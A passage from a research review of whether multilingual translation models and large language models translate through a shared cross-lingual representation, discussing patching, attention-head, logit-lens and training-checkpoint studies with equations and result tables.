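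The improvement came with a decline in high-resource languages, which lost 0.5 BLEU on Wikipedia text and 0.8 on TED talks compared with ordinary training. On Wikipedia text, 13 of the 17 got significantly worse. Stap's 2026 summary of the thesis nevertheless describes the training loss as maintaining high-resource performance. The decline fits the assumption behind RTP that resembling weaker languages does harm. High-resource languages may also need details that the training loss removes. Boggia and colleagues similarly found that more sharing between languages lowered scores on tests of meaning.

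### Borrowing another language's translation memory

Stap's thesis adds a more direct test of whether one language can use another's representations. For this he used the 418-million-parameter version of M2M and a method called nearest-neighbour translation. The model first processes a set of known translations. At every step, a datastore records the decoder's final vector $k_j$ and the English token $v_j$ that came next. During translation, the system finds the stored vectors closest to the decoder's current vector $h$ and lets their tokens vote:

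$$p(y)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(y),\qquad p_{\text{kNN}}(y)\propto\sum_{j:\,v_j=y}e^{-\lVert k_j-h\rVert^2/\tau}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the datastore's influence, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much more the closer neighbours count than the distant ones. The model's parameters do not change. The table gives BLEU into English, with the number of stored tokens in brackets.

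| Source language | No datastore | Own datastore | Another language's datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 19.2 | 20.9 (116,000) | Ukrainian: 22.4 (2.9 million) |
| Bosnian | 31.5 | 33.1 (146,000) | Croatian: 36.0 (3.3 million) |
| Georgian | 10.8 | 14.7 (332,000) | Greek: 12.9 (3.5 million) |

Belarusian and Bosnian gained more from a relative's large datastore than from their own small one. A larger datastore also contains more English, which could explain the gain, and among the Slavic languages datastore size and translation quality correlated at 0.88. But size does not explain all the results, since Bosnian scored one BLEU point higher with the Croatian datastore than with the Russian one, which has 5.6 million tokens, and Georgian did best with its own.

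When Stap combined the datastores of 51 languages to translate Norwegian, Norwegian made up 0.34% of the entries but 6.05% of the retrieved tokens, while Japanese made up 4.6% of the entries but only 1.2% of the retrieved tokens. The decoder's vectors therefore still depend on the source language, as in Kudugunta's model.

Stap also fitted a linear map from Belarusian vectors to those of each of 11 other Slavic languages. Searching with the mapped vectors raised the average score only from 21.3 to 21.6. Either the languages' vectors already matched well or a linear map could not correct the remaining differences. The experiment compares only vectors from the end of the decoder, where much of the content is already English, so it provides little evidence about whether the encoder's representations are interchangeable.

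## Whether large language models translate through a shared space

Large language models learn to translate mostly from general text, and unlike the models built with a shared layer, they have no component designed to hold an interlingua. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* that one forms anyway. In their account, the model converts the source sentence into features common to many languages and tasks, then generates the translation from them. They found good evidence that translation directions share components, and that a model can get better at translating from a language without new example translations. Their experiments do not show that French and German sentences with the same meaning produce interchangeable representations.

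### One text for source and translation

Most large language models are decoder-only, so they have no separate encoder and no cross-attention. The source sentence and its translation are parts of one text, which the model continues. Brinton and colleagues' prompts contain two example translations, the new source sentence, and then the name of the target language followed by a colon, after which the model writes the translation. Just before the model writes "perros", self-attention can take information directly from "dogs" earlier in the prompt.

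Decoder-only language models have no encoder output to examine, so researchers look for a shared space in the token vectors of the middle layers. Example translations in the prompt act like a target-language tag in front of the source, because they come before the new source sentence and its vectors can therefore depend on the target language.

### Predicting BLEU from separate abilities

If translation runs through a common space, the BLEU score from language $S$ to language $T$ should depend on how well the model reads $S$ and writes $T$, but not on the particular combination. Brinton and colleagues measured the model's ability $l$ in each language without any translation, then fitted two formulas to the BLEU scores $t_{ST}$:

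$$t_{ST}=\beta_0+\beta_S l_S+\beta_T l_T,\qquad t_{ST}=\beta_0+\beta_S l_S+\beta_T l_T+\beta_{ST}\,l_S l_T$$

The table gives the share of the variance in BLEU that each formula explains for Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, across 18 languages.

| Measure of ability | Llama, linear | Llama, with interaction | Aya, linear | Aya, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 73.9% | 74.1% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
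| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | 29.4% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 23.6% |
| Predicting ordinary text | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The interaction term adds almost nothing, which Brinton and colleagues take as evidence against mechanisms specific to a language pair. But the term is the product of two general scores, so it would miss most such mechanisms. If Spanish and Polish had the same knowledge score, the formula would predict the same BLEU from either into Portuguese, even if Spanish's similarity to Portuguese helped. The link between BLEU and knowledge scores may also have a common cause, since models tend to do well on both in languages with plenty of training text.

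A second fit avoids the first of these problems. It gives every language one number as a source and one as a target, estimated from the BLEU scores themselves:

$$t_{ST}\approx\mu+\alpha_S+\beta_T$$

Across 552 directions between 24 languages, this explains 93% of the variance for Llama and 88% for Aya. Effects specific to a language pair can account for at most the remaining 7% and 12%, respectively.

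Most of the explained variance comes from the target language. Average BLEU varied 9.3 times as much between target languages as between source languages for Llama, and 3.9 times as much for Aya. These ratios imply roughly the following division:

| Share of the variance in BLEU | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Target language | 84% | 70% |
| Source language | 9% | 18% |
| Neither alone | 7% | 12% |

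BLEU scores are not comparable across target languages. Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, point out that "I will have been programming" is five words in English but could be a single word in a language like Turkish, so a Turkish translation has far fewer chances for a partial match. They trained 40 separate models on the same European Parliament sentences and measured how many bits of information about the translation each model got from the source. The English-to-Finnish model had a lower BLEU score than the Finnish-to-English model (30.5 compared with 38.2) but got more information from its source (98.0 bits compared with 92.1).

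$\beta_T$ absorbs any constant advantage of this kind, which improves the fit without showing how the model translates. Comparing only scores with the same target language removes the advantage. By the same rough division, the source language then explains about 57% of the variance for Llama and 60% for Aya. This comparison is too strict, because it also removes real differences in how well the models write each language. Separate abilities therefore explain between 57% and 93% of the variance for Llama, depending on how much of the difference between target languages is real.

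Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that the strong influence of the target language may be an artefact of BLEU. Switching to a neural metric would not fully solve the problem. *XQ-MEval* (2026) inserted the same number of serious errors into human translations in nine languages and scored the results with nine metrics. With five errors per sentence, scores varied between languages by 8% of their average for COMET, 10% for spBLEU and 29% for xCOMET, a newer version of COMET. The test probably makes spBLEU look better than it is, because the translations matched the reference wording except where errors had been inserted.

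Fitting the same formula to separately trained bilingual models would be a useful control. Those models cannot share a space, so if their scores were just as additive, the 93% figure would not be evidence of a shared space.

### Heads shared across 56 directions

Brinton and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that translation depends on. They took a correct translation $r$ and two prompts that differ only in the final source sentence. In $p_{\text{orig}}$ it is the sentence that $r$ translates, and in $p_{\text{cf}}$ it is an unrelated one. The model's preference for $r$ after the right source is

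$$M=\log\frac{P(r\mid p_{\text{orig}})}{P(r\mid p_{\text{cf}})}$$

If $r$ has a log-probability of −20 after the right sentence and −60 after the wrong one, $M$ is 40. The researchers then swapped one head's output at the final colon, $z_{\text{orig}}$, for its output in the other prompt, $z_{\text{cf}}$. If $M$ falls to 39, the head has an effect of 1.

Testing all 1,024 heads of Llama this way on 100 examples in each of 56 directions would take over five million runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects from the slope of $M$ instead:

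$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(z)=\nabla_z M\cdot(z_{\text{orig}}-z_{\text{cf}})$$

A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all heads. The estimate is exact only if $M$ changes linearly between the two outputs, so large effects need to be checked by actually removing the heads.

The most important heads were in layers 13 and 14 of Llama's 32 layers, and in layers 15 to 20 of Aya. The strongest Llama head had an average effect of 1.08. This dropped to 0.20 when $r$ translated neither source sentence, so the head does more than make fluent text more likely. Nine of Llama's top ten heads ranked among the 30 most important in all 56 directions between eight languages, and the tenth did so in 55. Each head's effect also nearly always had the same sign across directions, either favouring the correct translation or working against it. Hebrew and Hindi deviated most.

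This is strong evidence against a separate mechanism for every language pair, but weaker evidence for a common representation, since one head could pass on differently coded information for each language. The researchers always swapped outputs between two prompts with the same source and target languages. Moving a head's output from a German prompt into a French one would have tested whether the head codes information the same way for both languages. They also intervened only at the last token of the prompt and, as they note, missed whatever happens at earlier positions.

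### Removing ten heads

For each target language, Brinton and colleagues removed the ten heads that most favoured the correct translation by replacing their outputs with averages. BLEU fell in all eight target languages for both models, by about twice as much as when they removed ten random heads from the same layers. Removing the chosen heads also weakened the model's preference for right over wrong answers to knowledge questions more than removing random heads did, so some of what these heads do is useful outside translation.

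The results for grammar are less clear. The table shows how removing heads changed the models' preference for grammatical sentences, averaged over eight languages. Before removal, the preference was 8.64 for Llama and 7.08 for Aya.

| Heads removed | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that favour the correct translation | −0.092 | −0.026 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Ten that work against the correct translation | +0.179 | +0.072 |
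| Random heads from the same layers | −0.006 | −0.024 |

Removing the helpful heads changed the preference for grammatical sentences by about 1% or less, which in Aya was no more than removing random heads did. Brinton and colleagues argue that the result still suggests reuse because the preference fell in all eight languages, but removing random heads also lowered it in seven of the eight. The heads that work against the correct translation are better evidence of overlap, since removing them strengthened the preference in every language and random removal did not. However, these heads might simply lower the model's confidence in any likely text, which would make them general components but not part of a shared space of meanings.

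The same heads also had little effect when the model repeated a sentence without translating it (0.14 for the strongest Llama head). This suggests that the heads are partly specialised for translation, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because repeating a sentence does not require understanding it. Brinton and colleagues accept that the heads are "not completely task-agnostic" and expect models to use other translation mechanisms too.

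### Learning Xhosa without translations

If a model already writes good English and can link other languages to it through shared features, learning more Xhosa should be enough to improve its translation from Xhosa to English. Brinton and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller TinyAya-3B on 100 million tokens. They trained one version of each model on ordinary text, 80% of it Xhosa and the rest English, French and German, and the other on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations.

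| Direction | Model | Before | Ordinary text | Parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English | Llama | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Xhosa to English | TinyAya | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English to Xhosa | Llama | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| English to Xhosa | TinyAya | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| French to English | Llama | 43.27 | 42.28 | 38.87 |
| French to English | TinyAya | 40.70 | 40.26 | 38.11 |

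Ordinary text produced 99% of the gain that parallel text did for Llama, and 73% for TinyAya. This is the most convincing of the three results, because a mapping specific to Xhosa and English should need examples of that mapping. However, the models had to know some of the connection between the languages beforehand, and Brinton and colleagues do not claim that it could form without parallel text in the original training.

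The models were already strong in English, the target language, so they only had to learn to process Xhosa better. For translation from English into Xhosa, ordinary text gave Llama 38% of the gain that parallel text did. For TinyAya, ordinary text worked slightly better than parallel text, but every score into Xhosa is too low for usable translation.

The comparison may also understate the value of parallel text. Only the ordinary text included French and German, and the versions trained on parallel text became worse at translating from French. If they lost some general ability, this could have lowered their Xhosa scores too. The researchers suggest adding the same extra languages to the parallel text. Part of the gain may be unrelated to Xhosa, since fine-tuning Llama on ordinary German text raised the Xhosa-to-English score by 2.3 BLEU, although Thai text had no such effect.

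### Separate heads for meaning and language

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) separated two requirements of translation, preserving the meaning and using the right output language. They prompted models of up to 27 billion parameters with five example translations, corrupted in one of two ways. In one version, the translations were correct but in a mixture of languages, so the prompt no longer indicated a target language. In the other, they were in the right language but unrelated to their source sentences. The researchers then restored each attention head's normal output and measured how much more likely the correct next token became.

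Fewer than 1% of heads mattered much, and they were largely the same in all 20 translation directions, each of which included English. "Language heads" repaired the first kind of damage and "translation heads" the second. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads for each kind had about 23% of their heads in common (a Jaccard index of 0.13). This overlap is small but well above the 5% expected by chance.

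Removing the two kinds of head also has different effects. When Lasnier and colleagues removed 1% of the language heads, Gemma could no longer keep to the target language when translating from English, and mixed several languages in a sentence. When translating into English, it stayed in English whichever heads they removed, but removing the translation heads made the translations much worse. They conclude that English is the model's default output language, which the language heads have to override.

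They then averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts and added the averages back while the model processed a source sentence with no instruction or examples. Doing this with about 1% of each kind of head made Gemma translate about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. The averages for translation heads could come from another translation direction with little loss, except when Wolof was involved. The averages for language heads determined the output language.

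The transferable vector is an average over many sentences, so it cannot contain the meaning of any particular one, as an interlingua would. It seems to encode the instruction to write something equivalent to the source. The content still has to come from the source sentence, and the experiment does not show what form that content takes.

In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) found much the same for single words. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. They extracted one from English–French, English–German or English–Spanish word pairs and added it to three models with two to three billion parameters. This raised the correct translation in the ranking of likely next tokens in all ten target languages they tested. For "password", the tokens that gained most in Llama included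 Spanish "contraseña" and Czech "heslo".

The method makes this result more likely. The researchers found the important heads by shuffling the translations among the example words, which breaks the link between a word and its translation but leaves the target language visible. This procedure is unlikely to select heads that choose the language. Between six and eight of the top ten heads were the same for all extraction directions. Laiyk and colleagues note that a better rank does not mean a correct translation, since a word can rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place and still be far from the top.

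Removing the function vector's direction made translation worse but changed accuracy on general benchmarks, including knowledge questions in three languages, by at most two points. This need not conflict with Brinton and colleagues' finding that translation heads also help with knowledge questions. Brinton and colleagues removed everything ten heads contribute, whereas Laiyk and colleagues removed a single direction, and a weaker preference for the right answer may not change which answer the model picks. The heads may support tasks other than translation, while this direction mainly signals that the task is translation.

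There is also some causal evidence that languages share pieces of content. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) identified a direction that separates negated sentences from affirmative ones. Adding or subtracting it during translation could switch the output between negative and affirmative, and directions extracted from one language could control negation in others. Negation is one simple feature, but unlike the task vectors, it is part of a sentence's meaning.

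### Neutral or English in the middle

*When Meanings Meet* (2026), a study of how shared concepts develop over training, summarises a common account of multilingual models in which they map the input into a shared concept space, process it there, and map the result to the output language. Researchers disagree about whether this space is language-neutral or English.

The case for English rests largely on the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ to the vector $h$ from a middle layer, as if it were the final one:

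$$p=\text{softmax}(W_U h)$$

Using this method, Wendler and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 passed through English words even when neither the source nor the target was English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, confirmed this for Llama 2 but found less English in Aya-23 and even less in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

The logit lens can also show English words when a representation is language-neutral. Suppose the first coordinate stands for the concept "dog" and the second for language, and the output vectors are (3, 0) for "dog", (2, 2) for French "chien" and (2, −2) for Spanish "perro". A middle-layer vector of (3, 0) has no language component, but its scores for the three words are 9, 6 and 6, so the logit lens gives "dog" a probability of 91%. This output matrix makes English the default, as Lasnier and colleagues'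 removal experiments suggest real models do.

Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with two alternatives on the same vectors. A tuned lens, which learns to map middle-layer vectors to final-layer ones, gave more weight to the language of the task. So did a probe that, like GMM dominance, checks which language's distribution a vector fits best. But the tuned lens may just be predicting the final output, and the study has no ground truth for deciding which method is right. It also covers only models with seven to nine billion parameters and includes no interventions. Still, it establishes that finding English words with the logit lens is not enough to show that a model translates through English.

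Training a model without English is a more direct test. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models with 178 million parameters on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. Another model got equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese only. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward layers using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. For each feature, the researchers computed the share $p_l$ of its activity in language $l$ and the entropy

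$$H=-\sum_l p_l\log p_l$$

On their scale, a feature active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

The average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so languages can share features in the middle layers without English. English still has an influence when it dominates the data. As its share of the data rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English features increased from 77% to 84%.

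A feature with high entropy is active in several languages but may not have the same meaning in each. A feature that responds to commas, for example, would have high entropy. Harrasse and colleagues partly address this by tracing the features behind individual predictions. They found that equivalent sentences in different languages used common groups of features in the middle layers. They call the shared space an architectural property, but this claim is too strong because they tested only a few small models and a four-layer version did not show the pattern. They also caution that much larger models may work differently.

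The middle layers still carry language-specific information, even though they also contain shared features. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) separates language from vocabulary by placing sentences that are spelled the same in Spanish and Portuguese after a sentence that is clearly in one language. It finds language-specific features throughout the models. This agrees with Holmström and colleagues' probes, which could identify the language at every layer.

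### Word order, language and content

If a model first formed a neutral meaning and only then turned to the target language, the target should have no influence until the content was settled. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests the sequence by activation patching. In one run, Llama 3 8B is about to translate "green car" into French, where the noun comes first. In another, it is about to translate "red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective does. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the Dutch run into the French one, at one layer at a time:

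| Layer of the copied vector | Next word | What has switched |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14 | "voiture" (French, car) | nothing |
| From 14 | "verte" (French, green) | word order |
| From 17 | "groene" (Dutch, green) | word order and language |
| From 19 | "rode" (Dutch, red) | word order, language and content |

At layer 14, the copied vector carries the Dutch word order, while later layers still take the language and content from the French prompt. The sequence was the same in eight of nine combinations of three models and three construction types. Copying the vector had a small effect on word order alone, raising the probability of the matching word by at most 0.10, and by no more than 0.02 in mGPT, the smallest model.

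The logit lens gave similar results. When Llama translated the German for "red apple" into French, the English word "apple" appeared in the middle layers before the French word did, in the position French grammar requires. English may therefore supply the words in these layers but not the grammar. No English appeared in mGPT, whose training data has no dominant language. The researchers conclude that translation is a series of steps rather than a single transfer through an abstract interlingua.

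Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a different sequence. They took texts that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied vectors from the successful runs into the failing ones. In three models, a default English signal appeared first, the content one layer later, and the target language last. The two studies disagree about whether the content or the target language is settled first, possibly because they use different tests. One tracks the choice of a single word in short constructed phrases, and the other tracks the repair of failed translations. Running both tests on the same models and sentences would show whether the tests explain the disagreement.

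## How shared representations form during training

When a finished model has both a shared space and good transfer between languages, the space may make transfer possible, or both may result from something else, such as plenty of training text. Researchers can learn more by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

Two 2026 studies examined language models of 1.7 billion parameters during training. *When Meanings Meet* found that early in training, EuroLLM could use concepts taken from other languages. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, followed a new model from the start of training and found that it learned to copy words before it learned to translate them. Neither study shows that a shared space causes transfer. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, tested that link more directly and found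 that better alignment did not increase transfer.

### Moving a concept into another translation

EuroLLM's developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens, mostly in European languages. *When Meanings Meet* applies activation patching to 26 of its checkpoints. Take the concept "mill". The researchers gave the model five example translations from Spanish into Polish, followed by Spanish "molino". They recorded the vectors at the last token of "molino", in layer 10 and every layer above it. They then did the same with other language pairs and averaged the vectors. With $C$ for the concept, $P$ for the set of language pairs and $j$ for the layer, the average is

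$$\bar h_C^{(j)}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}h_{C,\,a\to b}^{(j)},\qquad j\ge 10$$

Next, they had the model translate Estonian "seelik" (skirt) into English, but replaced the vectors at the end of "seelik" with the averages for "mill". If the model writes "mill", the concept came from the inserted averages and the output language from the prompt. The averages cover 42 language pairs, none of which includes Estonian or English. If the model had an unrelated code for "mill" in every language, averaging those codes would leave little information it could use.

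This tests what is being translated, whereas the averaged translation heads found in fully trained language models carry only the instruction to translate. It is close to a test of interchangeability, but only for single nouns. The researchers used 256 pairs of concepts, with output in English, Russian or Chinese, and counted an output as correct only if the whole word matched.

### Early appearance and differences between languages

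For most language pairs, patching produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did, from early in training. The first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, which is only 1.2% of EuroLLM's training but more text than the model in *Copy First, Translate Later* was trained on in total. The study therefore shows that the shared space existed early, but not how it formed.

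Two other models don't fill this gap. The first checkpoint of the multilingual model Apertus comes even later, after 210 billion tokens, and patching already worked there. OLMo-2 has a checkpoint after 1 billion tokens, and patching became more accurate as training continued. But its training text was English, with other languages present only by accident, so the slow improvement may reflect a lack of data in those languages.

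The researchers also tested whether an English concept space formed first, by taking the patch from a prompt that copies English words. When the output was English, this patch initially worked best, though the multilingual average did nearly as well. For Chinese and Russian output, the multilingual average did equally well or better. This is good evidence that the model did not first build an English concept space and attach other languages to it later, at least after 48 billion tokens.

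Patching improved English output most, Chinese less and Russian least. English also had the largest share of the training text (33% to 50%), followed by Chinese (3% to 4%) and Russian (2% to 3%). The researchers suggest that languages with more data are better aligned with the shared space, but three languages are too few to establish this link. The scoring may also put Russian at a disadvantage, because it counts the right meaning in the wrong grammatical form as a complete failure, and more of the Russian errors were of this kind.

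Translation of Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian words improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers added parallel text, some of which did not involve English. The researchers credit this text, but the developers also reduced the share of English and raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34%, so any of these changes could have helped.

### Gains that are not better translation

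Comparing patched with ordinary translation is biased in favor of the patch. In ordinary translation, the model has to derive the concept from the Estonian word, while the patch supplies a concept already derived from other languages. A gain from patching therefore does not mean that the model has become better at translating.

Native speakers examined the patched outputs and found a second reason for caution. French "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". EuroLLM sometimes translated it as "avocado", but with the patch it wrote "attorney", the answer in the test set. Most other languages use separate words for the two, so averaging across languages leaves only the meaning that their words share. The patch thus resolved an ambiguity that the French word alone leaves open. It also changed the translation of Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow", although either can be correct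 depending on context.

In other cases, the patch stopped the model from copying the source word. Without the patch, EuroLLM copied French "tour", which is also an English word, instead of translating it as "tower", as it did with the patch. The annotators labelled only patched outputs systematically, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from such cases.

More of the model's wrong answers were partly right (for example, "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt") than entirely wrong. The averaged vectors evidently contained part of a concept's meaning even when the model didn't produce the exact word.

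### Copying before translating

For *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner and colleagues trained their own model on 37 billion tokens and saved 200 checkpoints. Half the text was English, and the rest was divided equally among German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese. They did not deliberately include any translations. At each checkpoint, the model translated 100 words in each of 72 language directions after seeing five examples.

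| Tokens processed | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | Copying an answer from the five examples peaks at 33.6% of outputs |
| 7.5 billion | Copying the source word becomes more common than copying an example |
| 9.5 billion | Accuracy reaches 94% at repeating a word and over 90% on simple grammar tests in six European languages |
| 11 billion | First correct translations that share no token with the source word |
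| 37 billion | 32.1% of translations are correct |

In the first phase, up to about 11 billion tokens, the model learned grammar and copying at the same time. It first copied any word in the prompt, then narrowed to the word that needed translating. In the second phase, the model made fewer copying errors and correctly translated more words that look nothing like their translations. Körner and colleagues attribute this to a generalising mechanism that uses representations shared between languages.

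Copying is sometimes correct. For example, "ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. Such cases make up 4.4% of the test, and the model got about 90% of them right. Its accuracy on them dipped slightly early in the second phase, as if it had begun to suppress copying even where copying was correct. At the end of training, copying errors were most common between Spanish and Portuguese and between Japanese and Chinese, the pairs for which copying is also most often correct.

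Copying part of a word can cause a less obvious error. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, the model wrote "irréparable" instead of "erroné". It copied the first token, "irr", and completed it as a French word with a different meaning.

### Layers that copy and layers that translate

Körner and colleagues used a method called ExPLAIND to link copying to parts of the model. It follows how the model's loss on a test example, such as a word translation, changes during training, and divides that change among the model's parameters and training examples. In the first phase, the method linked copying to the attention value weights in the lowest three layers. Halving these weights in the final model reduced exact copies from 2,203 to 964 out of 7,200 outputs and lowered translation accuracy by less than four percentage points. Doubling them almost tripled copying.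 These results are strong evidence that the weights help determine whether the model copies.

The evidence that specific weights suppress copying is weaker. ExPLAIND linked the decline of copying in the second phase to weights in layers 6 to 9, but both doubling and halving them made the model copy its examples more often. The researchers suggest that these layers control where the model copies from as well as whether it copies. The extra copying might also just result from damage to the model, and rescaling randomly chosen weights would help test this.

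Researchers studied the generalising mechanism by combining layers from different checkpoints. They kept the final model's bottom layers (0 to 9) and top layers (16 to 23) but took the middle layers from an earlier checkpoint. When the middle layers came from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. The middle layers were therefore nearly finished by then, and most later improvement came from the layers around them.

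In the first half of training, early top layers did about as well when combined with the final bottom and middle layers, so the middle layers are not a special case. The experiment shows only that the middle layers were good enough for translation, not that they represented different languages in the same way. Körner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the representations directly.

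Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, provide separate evidence that some attention heads copy individual tokens, while others copy the meaning of whole words and are responsible for word translation. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Translation therefore does not seem to depend on token copying in a trained model, though it might still need copying as a stage in training.

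### Translations in the training text

Ordinary web text contains some translations by chance. Körner and colleagues searched their training text for likely translations between pairs of languages. The share of sentences that had one ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish. These rates stayed constant throughout training, so a sudden increase in translations cannot explain the start of the second phase.

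The translations may still have been necessary. Using ExPLAIND, the researchers estimated how adding parallel sentences to a training batch would affect copying and translation, and the results support a role for such text. But the parallel sentences were made up for the test, and the method does not establish causes. Training the same model again without the accidental translations would directly test whether they were necessary.

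The researchers also tried to predict when the model would first translate a word correctly. They used the number of times the source word, the translation and both together had occurred up to that point. These counts explained only 8.7% of the variance, but this probably understates the importance of frequency. Suppose one word occurs 100 times per billion tokens and the model learns it after 12 billion tokens, while another occurs 50 times per billion and takes 24 billion. The model learned the more frequent word twice as fast, but each word had occurred 1,200 times when the model learned it. Counting occurrences per billion tokens would avoid this problem.

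### Two kinds of copying

Translation models can copy too, as Aji and colleagues' child models did with Indonesian before they had trained on it. Both kinds of model seem to copy when they cannot translate a word. In both, copying sometimes produces a correct answer and becomes less common with further training.

Körner's model, however, copied before it could translate, whereas a child model starts with its parent's ability to translate and copies because the new language is unfamiliar. The child's copying shows how a trained translator handles unknown tokens, so it is not evidence that the parent went through a copying phase.

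The training goals differ as well. General text is often repetitive, so a language model benefits from learning to copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training set in which a model could predict 31.7% of tokens by finding an earlier occurrence of the previous token and copying the token that followed it. A parent model trains on sentences paired with translations, where copying helps mainly with names, numbers and similar items.

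Copying also works differently in the two architectures. Aji's models copy from a separate encoder through cross-attention, and they use the same vector for each token in the input and the output, which may make copying easy. Körner's model copies from earlier in the same text through self-attention, and its published layer sizes and parameter count imply that it has separate input and output vectors for each token. It can also copy from the examples in its prompt, which a child model does not have.

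Translation models trained from scratch may have no copying phase. *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021) followed English-to-German and English-to-Russian models through training. For the first 500 steps, the English-to-Russian model produced only the ten most frequent target tokens. It then learned common phrases, came close to translating word by word, and finally learned to reorder words more. A decoder-only version went through the same stages, so the architecture alone does not explain the difference from Körner's model. But the study did not measure copying, and its encoder-decoder models had separate vocabularies for the two languages, which makes copying harder.

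*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* suggests a way to test whether a model has to learn to copy before it learns to translate. Its training method ignores the loss on tokens that a model could predict by copying, which reduces the pressure to learn to copy. If a multilingual model trained this way learned to translate as quickly as usual, the copying phase would be a by-product of ordinary text, not a step towards translation.

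### Better alignment without more transfer

Alignment may appear before transfer without causing it, so Von Rad and colleagues varied alignment and measured the effect on transfer. They trained models with one billion parameters on English and one other language (German, French, Arabic or Chinese), using tokenisers built for 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. Every tokeniser had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, so those built for fewer languages had more tokens for each language.

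They measured alignment as the share of sentences whose translation was closer than any other sentence, in both directions. For transfer, they compared the loss $L$ of the bilingual model with that of a model trained on the same amount of text in the target language alone:

$$T=\frac{L_{\text{mono}}-L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

A positive value means that the second language helped. The transfer columns in the table are averages over the four language pairs.

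| Languages in the tokeniser | First layer with 90% alignment, English–German | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

German and English became aligned three layers earlier with the two-language tokeniser than with the largest one. Transfer differed little between tokenisers, and the differences were not statistically significant in either direction.

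This counts against a simple rule that more alignment brings more transfer, but the test has limits. The tokeniser mainly affected alignment in layers 0 to 8, while the upper layers were well aligned in every case. If transfer depends on the upper layers, changing the tokeniser would not be expected to affect it. Each language also had about 11 billion tokens of its own text by the end of the comparison, so it had little to gain from transfer. The similarity loss that Stap and colleagues added to a translation model did help its low-resource languages.

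Alignment can arise even when transfer between languages is impossible. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found that language models trained separately, each on one language, develop representations that a single rotation can map onto each other. Some of the similarity between languages' representations in a jointly trained model may therefore come from what the languages have in common rather than from transfer.

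### What to measure in translation models

A study of how parent-child transfer develops would need frequent checkpoints early in the child's training, when the model shifts from copying words to translating them. At each checkpoint, researchers should count copied words, correct translations and outputs in the wrong language. They should also separate words that share tokens with their translations from words that do not. BLEU alone would not capture some of the changes. In Voita and colleagues' study, BLEU rose by only 0.4 in the second half of training, while word order continued to change considerably.

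Researchers would also need to test the encoder's output at the same checkpoints. Nearest-neighbour search, with shuffled sentences as a baseline, could show when the child's language becomes aligned with the parent's. To test whether the decoder can use the shared representation, researchers could patch in a concept's representation averaged over other languages, as in *When Meanings Meet*. The patch would have to replace the encoder's output for the source word, because the decoder receives the source only through cross-attention. Single words are the easiest to start with because they avoid differences in word order.

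Comparison models matter just as much. A child model trained without a parent would show how much alignment and translation improve from the child's own data alone. For joint training, the comparison should be a bilingual model trained on the same additional target-language text but not on translations made by a multilingual model. Combining the encoder, cross-attention and decoder from different checkpoints could show which part was limiting translation quality at each stage.

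If alignment rose before the child model's advantage appeared, this would be consistent with shared representations causing transfer, but a third change could still explain both. To test whether shared representations cause transfer, researchers would also have to alter alignment during training while leaving the data unchanged, for example with one loss that pulls the representations of translations together and another that keeps them apart. They would need to check that neither loss harms translation in a bilingual model, which has no other source language to learn from.
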